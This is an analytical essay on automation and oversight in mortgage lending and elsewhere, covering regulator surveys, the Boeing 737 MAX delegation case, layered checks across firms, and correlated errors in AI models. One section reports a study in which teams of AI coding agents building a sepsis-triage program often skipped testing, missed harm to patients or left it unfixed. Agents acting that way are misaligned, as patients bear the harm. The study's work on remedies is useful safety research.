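Lenders make decisions every day, but regulators examine them only at intervals. Suppose a lender decides 1,000 files a week and a regulator visits once a year, so that an error is on average six months old when examiners arrive. If one of the lender's forty reviewers misreads a rule, the mistake affects about 25 files a week, or 650 in six months. If a model that decides every file makes the same mistake, it affects all 1,000 a week, or 26,000 in six months.

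But the model's mistake is much easier to find. Examiners who read 20 files at random will see it in every one, whereas they have a 60 percent chance of missing the reviewer's mistake, which appears in only one file out of forty. Faster decisions therefore increase the damage an error does before the visit but make the error less likely to continue afterward.

Supervision is even harder when the lender keeps changing its model. An error may appear and disappear between examinations, and the version that made the decisions may no longer exist when examiners ask to test it. If automation were changing faster than examiners could review it, there would be more model versions per examination and more customers harmed by each error that examiners eventually found.

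Regulators collect information much more slowly than this. Fewer than half of the authorities that answered the Financial Stability Board's survey gathered data on AI every year, and none did so more often. The Board points to more current public sources, such as a US Census Bureau survey published every two weeks. That survey asks whether a business uses AI or plans to, which is of little help to an examiner who wants to know what a particular model is used to decide.

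### Borrowed tools and staff

An understaffed regulator may accept a firm's own tests of its model, or even let the firm's employees check it. It may also rely on private auditors or credit ratings, which have their own problems. If the regulator came to rely more on the firm, examination records would show examiners rerunning fewer of the firm's tests and finding fewer problems that the firm had not already reported.

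Much of what financial regulators know about AI already comes from the firms they regulate. According to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), surveys of firms are the most common way to collect data on adoption. Participation in most reporting is voluntary, which authorities told the FSB can bias the sample. Firms' labels also vary, with some calling a model they bought and then modified "third-party" and others calling it "internally developed".

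Examiners and firms may also use the same software. In the Cambridge survey, 76 percent of financial firms and 48 percent of regulators used OpenAI's models. An examiner may therefore use a model to review work that the same model helped a lender produce.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

In a well-documented case from aviation, a regulator relied on a company's own staff. The case involves delegation, not AI, so it can show how such dependence goes wrong but not that automation causes it.

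American law has allowed the government to delegate some aviation safety work since the 1920s. Under a rule from 2005, a company with proven competence can set up a unit of its own employees to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing has had this authority since 2009. More than 1,000 people in its unit approve designs, witness tests and inspect production. The law treats them as separate from Boeing while they do this work, and Boeing must keep their other duties from interfering, but it still pays them.

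Two Boeing 737 MAX airplanes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS, flight control software that could automatically push the airplane's nose down, contributed to both crashes. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an existing aircraft model, and communication gaps added to the problem. The FAA engineers who oversaw Boeing struggled to balance that job with certification work. The inspector general also concluded that the structure of the Boeing unit that did certification work for the FAA did not ensure its members were independent enough.

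In a 2020 law, Congress had already ordered a separate review by a panel of outside experts and FAA staff. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed over 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. Its findings appear in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Boeing had reorganized the unit to protect its members from pressure, and the panel thought this had helped. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the ranking that determines who is furloughed.

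Several of the panel's findings closely match the dependencies described above. Boeing's unit had enough people, but it was losing experience because senior staff had left or had retired during the pandemic. Those who remained had to do more of the delegated work, which left them less time to train others. FAA employees said their own oversight of Boeing had also lost experienced people. Some FAA staff had come to rely on members of Boeing's unit for information well beyond the unit's delegated duties, including about suppliers and quality control. FAA managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the members of Boeing's unit, without consulting either group.

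The FAA has since returned part of the authority it took from Boeing after the crashes and later concerns about production quality. Boeing can again issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each newly built airplane is safe to operate. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 airplanes. On July 17, 2026, after eight months of data showing consistent production quality, the FAA announced that Boeing could issue them for all airplanes of both types (FAA, 2026). FAA inspections and audits continue, according to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*.

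The MCAS failure happened earlier, when the FAA approved the design. The FAA now does more of that approval work itself. When it certified a smaller version, the MAX-7, in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety assessments and other new or safety-critical areas, and that the approval ended almost a decade of review (FAA, 2026).

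The case supports the worry about explanations more than the worry about recruits. A regulator can follow its procedures and still fail to understand the most important part of a product, because the company has the knowledge. Most of the loss of experienced staff came after the crashes, and the panel did not attribute it to delegation. A regulator facing automation could be worse placed than the FAA was in one respect. Boeing employed engineers who understood MCAS, so asking the right person the right question might have revealed the problem. A lender that has bought its model and dismissed its reviewers may employ no one who understands the model.

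Delegation also has the advantage of freeing inspectors for other work. When the FAA returned some authority to Boeing in 2025, it said this would let its inspectors spend more time watching the production process (FAA, 2025). A regulator that checks fewer finished products may oversee a company better if it uses the time saved to look where problems start.

### What regulators report about themselves

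In three recent surveys, financial authorities reported how well they are keeping up with AI. The first survey's results come from the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, by the Cambridge SupTech Lab and the consultancy Digital Transformation Solutions. "Suptech", or supervisory technology, is software that regulators use to oversee firms. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues reported the figures in an article for S&P Global written jointly with the consultancy. The second survey's dates come from The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

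| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| *State of SupTech Report 2025* (December 2025) | 148 supervisors worldwide | 56% had limited internal capacity to supervise technology-driven innovations; 54% had insufficient capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools and models |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (October 2025 to January 2026) | 130 authorities, of which 120 answered on data collection | 24% collected data on the industry's AI adoption; 34% planned to within two years; 43% had no plans to |
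| Financial Stability Board (early 2025) | 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization | A large majority collected data on AI adoption, but fewer than half did so every year |

The second and third surveys appear to conflict on how many authorities collect data on adoption, most likely because they covered different authorities. The FSB surveyed its own members, who come mostly from the largest economies and financial centers, while 79 of the 130 authorities in the Cambridge survey were in emerging or developing economies. An authority that ran a single survey of firms two years ago might also answer yes to one questionnaire and no to the other.

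The surveys show that regulators know less about what AI does than about who uses it. In the Cambridge survey, 16 percent of regulators collected data on model risk, data quality and governance, and only 5 percent on possible discrimination or on AI-driven market correlations, where many firms' models react in the same way. The FSB also found that few of its members gathered data on market correlations, and it described monitoring in general as "still at an early stage". Just over half of the supervisors that collected data on AI published even aggregate results, and other regulators and firms cannot learn from the data that the rest did not publish.

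These figures show a gap between regulators and the technology they oversee, but not that automation in the industry caused it. Most regulators never had many people who could assess an AI model, so the gap may come from a new task rather than a lost ability. All three surveys also rely on regulators' self-reports, and a regulator that wants a larger budget has some reason to emphasize its shortages. In the Cambridge survey, 79 percent of regulators prioritized investment in supervisory tools and skills, compared with 44 percent of firms.

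Comparing countries doesn't show whether automation weakens regulators either. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that firms in emerging and developing economies reported more advanced use of AI than firms in advanced economies. But only 10 percent of regulators in emerging and developing economies reported having moved beyond AI pilots, compared with 33 percent in advanced economies. Automation could have caused this gap by weakening regulators, but regulators in poorer countries had less money and fewer specialists long before their banks adopted AI, which could also explain it.

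Better evidence would come from tracking the same regulators over time. If one country's mortgage lenders automated in 2024 and a similar country's did in 2028, researchers could give examiners in both countries the same test files every year and compare how many errors they caught. The test would have to cover ordinary lending judgment as well as AI, because the claim is that regulators lose expertise they used to have.

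### Why automated decisions may be easier to oversee

Automation also lets regulators test a decision-maker as often as they like, which they could never do with human reviewers. An examiner cannot give a reviewer the same application twice and expect a fresh answer. With access to a lender's model, the examiner can submit 10,000 pairs of applications, each pair identical except for one detail, such as the neighborhood, and measure how much that detail affects the decision. The examiner doesn't need to know which applicants would have repaid, because any effect is a finding if the detail should not influence the decision.

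Complete records also help examiners find rare errors. Suppose a lender makes 50,000 decisions a year and one in 500 contains a particular error. An examiner who reads 100 files has an 18 percent chance of seeing the error at all. Software that searches all 50,000 files can find all 100 errors, if someone has described the error precisely enough to search for it.

In the opening example, a reviewer would notice the suspicious telephone number only if they handled all three files. A regulator with every lender's records could search the whole industry for shared numbers in minutes, and would catch a fraudster who applied to three different lenders, which no reviewer at a single lender could do. On this type of fraud, a regulator with good data may be better off than it ever was with forty reviewers to question.

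Some supervisors already work this way. Fernández and colleagues describe a tool at CONSOB, Italy's securities regulator, that checks bond documents for misleading environmental claims and has cut analysis time from four hours to ten minutes. A central bank they interviewed uses an AI agent to identify the main risks at the institutions it supervises. Reviews that took a week now take less than a day, and the agent can flag issues that people checking by hand might miss. South Korea's Financial Services Commission has about 130 financial institutions training a shared model to detect telephone scams, which is close to how pooling forgeries would help mortgage reviewers.

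Reported adoption is rising quickly. The World Economic Forum (2025) cites 197 financial authorities in 140 countries with at least one suptech tool, up from 54 that reported using one in 2022, though some of the increase may come from more authorities answering the survey. A June 2024 report by the Financial Stability Institute found that many authorities had deployed such tools but few had made them part of daily supervision, according to Starling Insights. In the Cambridge survey, regulators most commonly used AI to watch markets for misconduct, with 9 percent having fully deployed it for that purpose and another 22 percent testing it.

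The gap is wider for generative AI. Fernández and colleagues report that 30 percent of financial institutions had fully deployed it, compared with 2 percent of supervisors. They see supervisors' caution as partly deliberate, because supervisors must be able to defend their decisions in court. Examiners are as prone to automation bias as mortgage reviewers, and World Bank staff warn that relying too much on AI could seriously harm supervision. They also report a consensus among authorities in emerging economies that AI should assist supervisors' judgment without replacing it.

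Money and organization may explain much of the delay. *Making suptech work*, a study of 112 financial authorities in 97 countries, found that a dedicated suptech unit was the strongest driver of progress from experiments to working tools. If that relationship is causal, regulators could close part of the gap without waiting for the industry to train anyone. They would still need skilled staff of their own to use the tools and to deal with the risks from firms' technology, as *Smart supervision* (2025) points out.

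The argument that algorithms are easier to audit than people depends on someone auditing them. Of 263 financial firms in the Cambridge survey, 65 percent did not monitor their AI models for bias or discrimination, and 59 percent of the regulators that answered had no plans to collect data on it within two years. An auditor also needs legal access to every version of the model that the firm has used and to the inputs for each decision. A regulator can require lenders to keep all of these, and storage is cheap. If a supplier resists handing over its model, the regulator can still run the paired tests without seeing the code, as long as it can submit applications and read the results.

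Knowing what to test for is harder to require by law. Searching for shared telephone numbers is easy once somebody has thought of it, and the first person to think of it was probably reading files. Regulators could keep some of that experience by having examiners read a random sample of loan files themselves each year. At half an hour per file, 500 files would take one examiner a little over six weeks.

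## What happens when organizations along a supply chain remove their checks

Other companies that handle a loan can find a lender's mistakes, as regulators do. A mortgage application may go through a broker before it reaches the lender and through a mortgage insurer afterward, and each has a chance to notice a forged payslip. Engineers use the term "defense in depth" for several layers of protection, none of which has to be perfect. In a supply chain, the layers often belong to different organizations. For example, a pharmacist may question a doctor's prescription, or a bank may stop a payment that its customer's accounts department approved.

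### Three checks on the same error

Suppose a broker's staff catch 80 percent of the forged payslips they see, the lender's reviewers catch 70 percent, and the insurer's staff catch 60 percent. If their misses are unrelated, 2.4 percent of forgeries get past all three (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4).

| Check removed | Forgeries that get through | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 0 |
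| Broker's | 12% | 9.6 |
| Lender's | 8% | 5.6 |
| Insurer's | 6% | 3.6 |
| All three | 100% | 97.6 |

The three separate increases add up to 18.8 points, less than a fifth of the increase when all three checks disappear. Each firm's estimate is right only if the other two keep their checks. Removing the insurer's check adds 3.6 points, the smallest of the three increases, if the broker and the lender keep theirs, but 60 points if both have already dropped theirs.

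Firms could make this mistake even if they cared about everyone's losses. Suppose there are 1,000 forgeries a year, each one that gets through costs society 2 units, and each firm's check costs 200 units a year. Dropping a single check saves 200 but adds losses of 192, 112 or 72, depending on which firm drops it, so each firm concludes that its check is not worth the money. If all three drop their checks, they save 600 and cause 1,952 in extra losses.

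Keeping all three checks is wasteful too. The total cost of checks and losses is 648 with all three, 520 if only the insurer stops, and 2,000 if all three firms stop. If the insurer stops first and tells the others, the lender can work out that its check now prevents losses of 280, which gives it good reason to continue. But firms have little reason to tell others that they have stopped checking.

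### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which separate efforts combine into shared protection. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies them to computer systems and illustrates them with a walled city. The city's safety may depend on the total effort put into one wall, on that wall's lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one.

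Reporting the side effects of medicines is close to the total-effort case. Britain's Yellow Card scheme collects reports from doctors, pharmacists and patients, and a rare reaction becomes visible once enough reports arrive, whoever sends them. The three-check example is also a total-effort case. Checks that catch 80, 70 and 60 percent of errors halve the number of errors 2.32, 1.74 and 1.32 times, and the share that gets through depends only on the total of 5.38 halvings.

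In 2013, thieves took about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target after entering its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. This was a weakest-link case, because better security at Target's other suppliers would not have kept the thieves out.

The discovery of a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program that most Linux systems include, is an example of the best-shot case. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer, then hid code that would have let an attacker run commands on other people's machines. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the project, investigated why logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and described the backdoor on a public mailing list before it had reached most stable versions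 of Linux. His discovery protected everyone, and a second one would have added little. But it depended on luck and on an outsider with rare skill, and nobody knows how many similar backdoors remain undiscovered.

Firms free-ride for different reasons in each case. In Varian's model, a firm's payoff is Pv − cx, where P is the chance the system works, v is what the firm gains if it does, x is the firm's effort and c is the cost of each unit of effort. Suppose the chance of failure is e^(−F), where F is the total, smallest or largest effort, depending on the case. A firm acting alone then stops adding effort when the chance of failure falls to c/v. If c is 5, a lender with 20 at stake stops at 25 percent and an insurer with 100 at stake stops at 5 percent.

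| How efforts combine | Who makes an effort | Chance of failure if each firm decides alone | Best chance of failure for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Insurer only | 5% | 4.2% |
| Best shot | Insurer only | 5% | 4.2% |
| Weakest link | Both equally | 25% or more | 8.3% |

With total effort or best shot, the lender does nothing, because the insurer has already reduced the risk below the level at which the lender would pay to reduce it further. The shortfall grows with the number of firms. Ten firms with 100 at stake each would still face a 5 percent chance of failure, although 0.5 percent would be best for them as a group.

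Free-riding does not work in the weakest-link case, because a firm that does less than the others lowers its own protection too. The firm with the least at stake sets the level of protection for all, and extra effort by the others adds no protection. Identical firms can reach the best level if each trusts the others to do their part, but they can also get stuck at a lower one, since no firm gains by being more careful on its own.

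The order of decisions also matters. Dismissing reviewers is hard to reverse, so a firm that does it first can leave the checking to another firm. If the lender had 80 at stake instead of 20, the insurer could drop its check and rely on the lender to keep the chance of failure at 6.25 percent. The insurer would lose 1.25 in protection but save about 15 in effort. Varian shows that in the total-effort case, the system is never more reliable when firms decide in sequence than when they decide at the same time, and it can be less reliable.

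The right liability rule also depends on the case. In the total-effort case, a court can charge other firms' losses to whichever firm can prevent failure at the lowest cost. This generally fails in the weakest-link case, because a firm that expects full compensation has no reason to do its part. Varian's solution is to set a standard of care and hold any firm that falls below it liable.

### Whether extra checks make people careless

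In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. A larger force is more likely to include someone working with the attackers. Guards may relax because others are on duty, and people who feel better protected may take more risks.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how much guards relax as more are added. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also tried reductions of 15 percent and 5 percent of the remaining effectiveness. The table gives the combined effectiveness under each assumption.

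| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15 percent | Each loses 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn knew of no public data showing which column is closest to the truth, and recommended using exercises with mock attackers to measure it. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's argument and found that disloyal insiders could make a larger force less secure. In the simulation, shirking mostly wasted resources, but it also made the insider problem worse.

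The second column shows that, for reviewers, the objection holds only if effectiveness drops fairly sharply. If one reviewer catches 70 percent of errors alone, adding a second does harm only if each then catches less than about 45 percent, a drop of more than a third.

Experiments in some settings have found smaller losses. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images for a rare letter, as a stand-in for reading mammograms. Second inspectors, who could see the first inspector's marks, spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. In the last quarter of the test, the marks stopped appearing, leaving second inspectors to find nine targets on their own. Pairs found an average of 6.1 of the nine, and people working alone found 3.2. Pairs also raised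 more false alarms over the whole test, 4.3 compared with 1.6.

The results are worse when people have other work to do. Cymek describes an earlier study in which people monitored a simulated chemical plant alongside other tasks. People in pairs reduced their checking so much that together they did not check significantly more than one person working alone.

A reliable machine can have a similar effect. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to inspect circuit boards, some alone and others after a robot that had found every defect so far. When the robot then missed five defects, the students working after it caught most of them, but fewer than those working alone (an average of 3.3 against 4.2). They had looked at almost all of each board, but apparently with less attention.

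Some double checks may add almost nothing. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses may complete more than 90 percent of the required checks while doing only about 1 percent of them fully independently. Checks in which the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer had no significant benefit. A hospital could probably drop many of these checks safely and use the time for independent checks of the riskiest drugs, which is close to what the review recommends.

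Fewer checks are therefore likely to work better when later checkers see the earlier answer and have other work waiting, or when false alarms do about as much harm as misses. Careless checkers can also put in more effort. If the insurer in the first example raised its catch rate from 60 to 80 percent after the lender dropped its review, 4 percent of forgeries would get through instead of 8 percent. The insurer could respond this way only if it knew that the lender had dropped its review.

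### Pharmacists who catch doctors' errors

Pharmacies provide some of the best evidence that one organization catches another's mistakes. *Pharmaceutical interventions on prescriptions in Norwegian community and hospital pharmacies* (Vik, Weidemann and colleagues, 2020) covers 275,339 prescriptions at 15 pharmacies. Pharmacists made a change of potential clinical importance to 2,262 of them, or 0.8 percent. Vik and colleagues estimate from this rate that Norwegian pharmacists prevent more than 400,000 potentially important prescription errors a year.

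That estimate is probably too high. Hospital pharmacies supplied 43 percent of the sample and had a rate of 1.3 percent, compared with 0.5 percent in community pharmacies. Applying the community rate to Norway's 52 million annual prescriptions gives about 250,000 changes a year. Many of the changes, such as giving smaller tablets to a patient who had trouble swallowing, also didn't correct an error. Counting only wrong drugs, strengths and doses, harmful interactions, and drugs unsafe for the patient leaves 512 changes, or about one in every 540 prescriptions. At that rate, pharmacists would still catch nearly 100,000 errors a year.

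Norway had introduced electronic prescriptions partly to reduce prescription errors, but pharmacists made important interventions at about the same rate as in earlier studies. The doctors' software had not replaced the check at the pharmacy. Norwegian pharmacies earn more when they substitute a cheaper generic drug, but pharmacists receive no payment for catching an error. Catching errors mainly benefits patients and the hospitals that would have treated them.

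Pharmacists can also catch errors that software has passed. In *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control*, pharmacists at a Chinese center that prepares intravenous drugs rechecked prescriptions already approved by software. They judged 0.24 percent improper under the usual process and 1 percent under a process that gave them a larger role. If the two groups of prescriptions were similar, the usual process missed about three-quarters of the problems that pharmacists could have found.

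A downstream check can catch errors even when it covers only a small share of cases. At the hospital in *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist*, technicians passed only 1.3 percent of 145,574 prescriptions to pharmacists, who found 448 errors. Of the errors that the researchers could follow up, 94 percent were resolved. The study does not show how many errors were in the prescriptions that technicians did not pass on.

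An error can pass through several professionals without any of them noticing it. *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* describes 60 errors with cancer drugs, 25 of which began when a doctor wrote or copied out the prescription. All 25 reached the patient, though nurses stopped some errors that began in the pharmacy. The true share of prescribing errors that reach patients may be lower, because a pharmacist who corrects a prescription by telephone may never report it as an error.

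### Teams of AI agents

The same question arises when AI agents divide up the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

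Programs written by teams generally caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested. It was about 35 points for two others and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results on one task were therefore a poor predictor of how a team would do on another.

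Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the average gap on the sepsis task but explained the news results less well.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried a group chat, several forms of peer review, and instructions that made every programmer personally responsible for safety, but most of these obvious remedies were unreliable. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one named agent responsible for the whole system and able to change any file. All the models came from Anthropic, and the tasks tested how teams handled a conflict between two goals, so the results may not carry over to ordinary mistakes such as missing a forged payslip.

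### Agents that work for different organizations

Naming one responsible agent is easiest when a single organization runs the whole team. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes this case from those in which several organizations run agents under agreed rules and those in which agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. Under agreed rules, the organizations could appoint someone to watch the whole system, but each would have to give that person some power over its own agents. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to appoint such a person.

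Reid and colleagues also expect it to become harder to establish who caused a failure, since investigators may have to reconstruct a chain of actions from several organizations' records. That would weaken liability as a reason to keep checking. The problem still lies mostly in the future. In industry interviews in mid-2026, the researchers found that organizations rarely designed agents to coordinate with each other, and that customer-facing agents mostly did narrow tasks under strict limits.

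Consumers' software agents have begun to use services that firms built for people, so a firm can no longer assume that a person is at the other end. Suppose a grocery chain's software agent orders 1,000 crates of lettuce instead of 100. A sales clerk at the supplier who knew the customer would probably call to check. If the supplier has replaced the clerk with an agent that accepts any correctly completed order, the supplier ships all 1,000. Either firm could prevent this with a simple rule that holds unusually large orders for a person to confirm, but both may leave it out if each believes the other still has someone reading the orders.

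## Independent human judgment as protection against correlated errors

In the earlier example, the broker, the lender and the insurer let only 2.4 percent of forged payslips through because their misses were unrelated. If the lender and the insurer also miss every forgery that the broker misses, 20 percent get through, even though each firm catches as many as before. Firms that buy similar AI checkers could begin to miss the same forgeries without noticing. A person who judges cases independently could help prevent this. That is perhaps the best argument for keeping reviewers who are less accurate than the software.

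### What averaging can remove

Suppose a lender asks N models for the chance that an applicant will default and averages their answers. Assume that each model's errors average zero over many applicants and have variance σ², so σ² is the model's average squared error. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of the average is

σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

Each model's error is the sum of a part that all the models share, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging N models divides the variance of their own parts by N, because those errors partly cancel. The shared part is the same in every answer, so averaging doesn't change it. The variance of the average error therefore never falls below ρσ², however many models are added.

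The table uses a correlation of 0.77, which a study described below found for AI forecasts.

| Judgments combined | Error variance (multiple of σ²) |
|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 |
| Three models | 0.85 |
| One hundred models | 0.77 |
| Three models, if their errors were independent | 0.33 |
| Three models and an equally accurate, independent person | 0.46 |
| Three models and an independent person with three times the error variance | 0.66 |

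Adding even the less accurate person helps more than adding 97 models would, but the lender has to give that person the right weight, about 22 percent. If it weighted the person equally with the models' average, the variance would be 0.96, worse than with the models alone. The equally accurate person should get roughly the same weight as the models' average.

Correlation matters even more when a lender relies on at least one checker noticing a problem. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million cases. In the simulations, a correlation of only 0.2 raises this to about once in 2,000.

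### When a better algorithm leaves both firms worse off

Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models, as mortgage lenders do when they share underwriting software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even if the shared model is more accurate than what it replaces. In the paper's hiring example, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

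As a simplified example, suppose one candidate is worth 100 to whichever firm hires her and the others are worth nothing. A recruiter ranks her first half the time, and the algorithm does so 70 percent of the time. Otherwise, each ranks her last. The table shows a firm's expected gain.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 37.5 | 32.5 |
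| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5 | 35 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Yet if both adopt it, each expects 35 instead of the 37.5 it would expect if both used recruiters. At least one of two recruiters judging independently spots the candidate 75 percent of the time, while two firms using the same algorithm succeed only 70 percent of the time because they both find the candidate or both miss.

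If one firm then went back to its recruiter, it would lose 2.5 and the other would gain 17.5. The firm has no reason to count that gain, which is an external benefit of its independence. The total is highest, at 85, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its recruiter, so the example gives no reason to ban the algorithm.

Both firms end up worse off only if the algorithm is moderately better than a recruiter, finding the candidate between 67 and 75 percent of the time. Above that range, both firms would do better than if they each used a recruiter, although one algorithm and one recruiter would still be best overall. Below it, one firm would choose to keep its recruiter.

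The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are modest. The loss is about 4 percent in an example with three candidates, and in one with three firms, each firm's expected gain falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some assumptions about the errors in rankings, sharing an algorithm does no harm.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms choosing for themselves achieve at least half of the best possible total, however many firms and sources of advice there are. In the example, they achieve 70 out of 85. The proof assumes that every source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly, so it doesn't cover a systematically biased algorithm. It also assumes that no hire has negative value. But a bad loan has negative value, and Kleinberg and Raghavan show that when values can be negative, sharing an algorithm can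 turn an overall gain into a loss.

### How similar AI models' mistakes are

A lender that avoids its rivals' model may buy another that makes the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models on multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one public leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. More accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

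Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. When 20 firms each used a different model to choose the top quarter of applicants for interviews, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if firms had chosen at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably poor fits for the job. In a fuller simulation of the job market, firms hired the best applicants when they all used the latest models, even though the latest models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did. Applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred when every firm used the same model.

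The correlation of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions had already been settled, so the models might have seen some of the answers in training, but the correlation was 0.78 when the questions most likely to be affected were left out. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

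The 0.77 figure probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose two forecasters each give ten events a 70 percent chance and seven of them happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their errors are identical on every question. Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects uncertainty that nobody could have removed. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these come from earlier research that may have measured errors differently.

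Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain. The remainders were more strongly correlated between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same provider made no significant difference. The pattern is suggestive, but seven models form only 21 overlapping pairs, and probably only three of those pairs shared a provider. Kim and colleagues, who tested far more models, found that sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by 2 to 7 percentage points, an effect small enough that Ross and colleagues could easily have missed it.

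All of these models are now old. Kim and colleagues used models released no later than early 2025, Spiro's date from about 2024, and the most capable in Ross and colleagues' panel was Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which are much closer to the current frontier, on picking the better of two answers to a prompt. Their errors had correlations of 0.56 and 0.60 on two datasets, so three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. On the first dataset, leading models from different providers were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were with each other (0.40). Controlling for how hard each question was for weaker models barely changed the result on that dataset, so question difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the correlation.

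Large panels of models also make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. But high correlation isn't inevitable. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations over 62 tasks, while eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90.

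The shared error can fall even as the correlation rises, because the shared error is ρσ² and better models usually have a smaller σ². If a new generation raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.8 but halves σ² from 1 to 0.5, the shared error falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If σ² falls only to 0.8, the shared error rises to 0.64. A regulator would therefore need to track both ρ and σ².

### When similar behavior helps

Agreement between models is useful when they are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset in which AI traders received a signal of its true value. For all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random.

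The researchers then gave every AI trader eight pieces of commentary claiming that the signal was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were AI, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of random traders. Commentary with no consistent message did little harm.

This experiment mainly shows the danger of shared false information, which could also mislead a market of different models. It had no human comparison group, and people who read the same false reports might make the same mistake. A mortgage reviewer offers more protection by checking information the models did not receive, for example by phoning the applicant's employer.

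### Whether people's errors are independent

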